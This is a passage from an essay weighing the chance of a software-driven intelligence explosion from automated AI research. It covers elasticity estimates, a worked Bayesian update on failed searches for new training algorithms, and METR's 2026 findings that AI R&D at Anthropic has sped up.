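| Exactly 1 | Labor can partly replace it | (1 − γ)·λ > β |
| Below 1 | Extra labor soon becomes useless without more computation | β < 0 |

Here γ (gamma) is the weight of computation in research. A negative β would mean that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because human researchers alone could then cause an explosion.

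To estimate σ, they used data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to measure how far the companies shifted from staff to computation as computation became relatively cheaper. The estimate was 2.58, well inside the range where an explosion is possible. They then measured computation by the number of near-frontier experiments it could support. Each such experiment takes more computation as the largest models grow. With this measure, the estimate was −0.10. σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

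Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu knew the ratio of research to training computation only for OpenAI in 2024, where it was one to three, and applied it to every company in every year. The number of frontier experiments a company could run is therefore constant by assumption, and they acknowledge that this could badly distort the second estimate. The first estimate is also doubtful, because adding the size of training runs to the analysis changed the answer, which should not have happened if its model were right.

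The disagreement is about whether proxy tasks, which are small experiments, predict what works in large models. If they do, clever researchers can do a great deal with fixed hardware. The Chinchilla rule needed large models because its advantage hardly showed in small ones. However, Bansal and colleagues found that recent models could predict the results of ordinary experiments moderately well, which could save computation by letting researchers safely skip some of them.

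Forethought adds that better algorithms reduce the computation each experiment needs, and that automated researchers could catch bugs in advance and stop unpromising runs early. But Whitfill and Wu point out that if a company uses every gain in efficiency to train a more capable frontier model, a test near the frontier takes as large a share of its computation as before. Each new model also takes months to train, which Forethought expects to delay an explosion more than prevent it.

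For the middle case, σ = 1, suppose that in recent years software efficiency grew 3.5-fold a year, research computation fourfold and useful labor 1.6-fold, and that γ is 0.4. Combined research input then grew about 2.3-fold a year, which makes r about 1.5. If computation is held fixed, only labor's weight of 0.6 counts, and 0.6 × 1.5 is 0.9, just below the 1 needed for an explosion.

Small changes to those inputs reverse the forecast or make it much worse. The result is 0.99 if software efficiency grew fourfold instead, and 0.72 if computation has a weight of 0.48. More efficient training also makes models more capable, and if each doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings of research labor, the original 0.9 becomes 1.8. Nobody knows these quantities well enough to choose between the results, so about even odds of a take-off driven by software alone seem a fair summary.

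### A worked update

In such a forecast, a failed search should count only to the extent that the searcher could have succeeded. Suppose the two worlds from earlier, a rich one with 20 undiscovered deep ideas and a poor one with 2, are equally likely. Before any evidence, an automated researcher with real insight, which has a 50% chance of finding each idea, should find 5.5 of them on average.

Three other searchers then try in turn, and all of them find nothing. The blind search had a 0.1% chance of finding each idea, the mid-level agent 2% and the strong agent 25%. Each row includes the evidence from the rows above it:

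| Evidence | Likelihood ratio for the poor world | Probability of the poor world | Expected finds by the automated researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 50% | 5.5 |
| Blind search fails | 1.02 | 50.5% | 5.5 |
| Mid-level agent fails | 1.44 | 59% | 4.7 |
| Strong agent fails | 177 | 99.6% | 1.0 |

The blind search lowers the forecast by 0.04 ideas, the mid-level agent by 0.8, and the strong agent by 3.6. The strong agent's result leaves almost no chance that the world is rich.

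That last step depends on knowing that the agent is strong. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it only repeats the mid-level agent's search and so was certain to fail. The likelihood ratio then drops from 177 to 1.6, the probability of the poor world is 70%, and the automated researcher should still find 3.7 ideas. We can interpret a success without knowing the agent's strength. If the agent finds three deep ideas, the world can't be the poor one, and the automated researcher should find 8.5 of the 17 ideas that remain.

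Most of the searches of the past ten years belong in the first row or above it. The cell searches and Google's two optimizer searches could not find ideas that their search spaces could not express, so the likelihood ratio for those ideas is exactly 1. The agents that Prime Intellect asked for new methods in May 2026 fit the middle row better. They found no new methods that helped, while human contestants were posting new ones during the same weeks.

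OpenAI's models have shown something like deep insight in mathematics, but nobody has yet published a long search for new training algorithms by a model that had first passed a convincing test of insight in AI research. The published failures should therefore lower forecasts of automated research only slightly. Brunborg's n-gram method, which people found after two years of intense competition, is a reason to raise them again.

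### METR's findings of November 2026

AI companies presumably run stronger searches than anyone else. METR staff spent eleven weeks at one of them, Anthropic, between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

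According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's index of benchmark scores has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration.

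The result surprised some observers. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR also saw no diminishing returns strong enough to prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

This puts a rough minimum on the stock of undiscovered improvements. If Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress at the earlier pace in one year, and faster growth in computation was not the reason, then the field was not close to running out of ideas and still had improvements that would otherwise have taken another year to find.

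The findings do not show what kind of improvements these were, since better data, quicker debugging, more careful tuning and a new optimizer would all raise the same index. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that even this evidence often had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it did this to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If so, Anthropic knows useful things that its competitors don't, and any count of discoveries based on published work is too low. But the useful information could just as easily be computing budgets or staffing plans as deep ideas.

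The report also doesn't show whether the acceleration will last. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, warns that if it compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But the same doubling could also have come from a series of jumps from frequent new models, or from AI that makes human researchers twice as fast and then improves no further. Anthropic's computing power also kept growing during the period, so its experience doesn't test what would happen with fixed hardware. METR thinks the acceleration may have begun earlier than Anthropic recognized. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

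METR's other November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), measures how capable the searchers are by evaluating public models on work relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original measurements showed time horizons doubling every four months. The update adds much longer tasks and finds that some capabilities continue to improve exponentially. People had already completed the tasks used for comparison, so the result doesn't measure how many unknown algorithms exist, but it does show how quickly a failed search goes out of date. If the doubling time stayed at four months, an agent from a year ago had a horizon about an eighth as long as today's.

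In an explosion of the kind Cunningham and Shetty describe, doubling times would keep getting shorter. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so this result alone is not evidence of an explosion. METR also changed the set of tasks, which would make a small speed-up hard to detect.

The same update included tasks that depend on judgment, and the models did worse on them. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise finds the measured acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer. Choosing a research direction is harder to check, and a deep idea about training often begins with that choice. The speed at which agents find algorithms already within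 their reach may therefore be improving faster than the range of algorithms they can find.

Informed forecasters still disagree about automated research. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AIs more competent than any human expert, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Moving someone from 50% to 20% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. If the two disagreed only about the size of the stock of undiscovered algorithms, and the worked example were roughly right, that evidence would be about 77 independent failures by blind searches, or four by mid-level agents.
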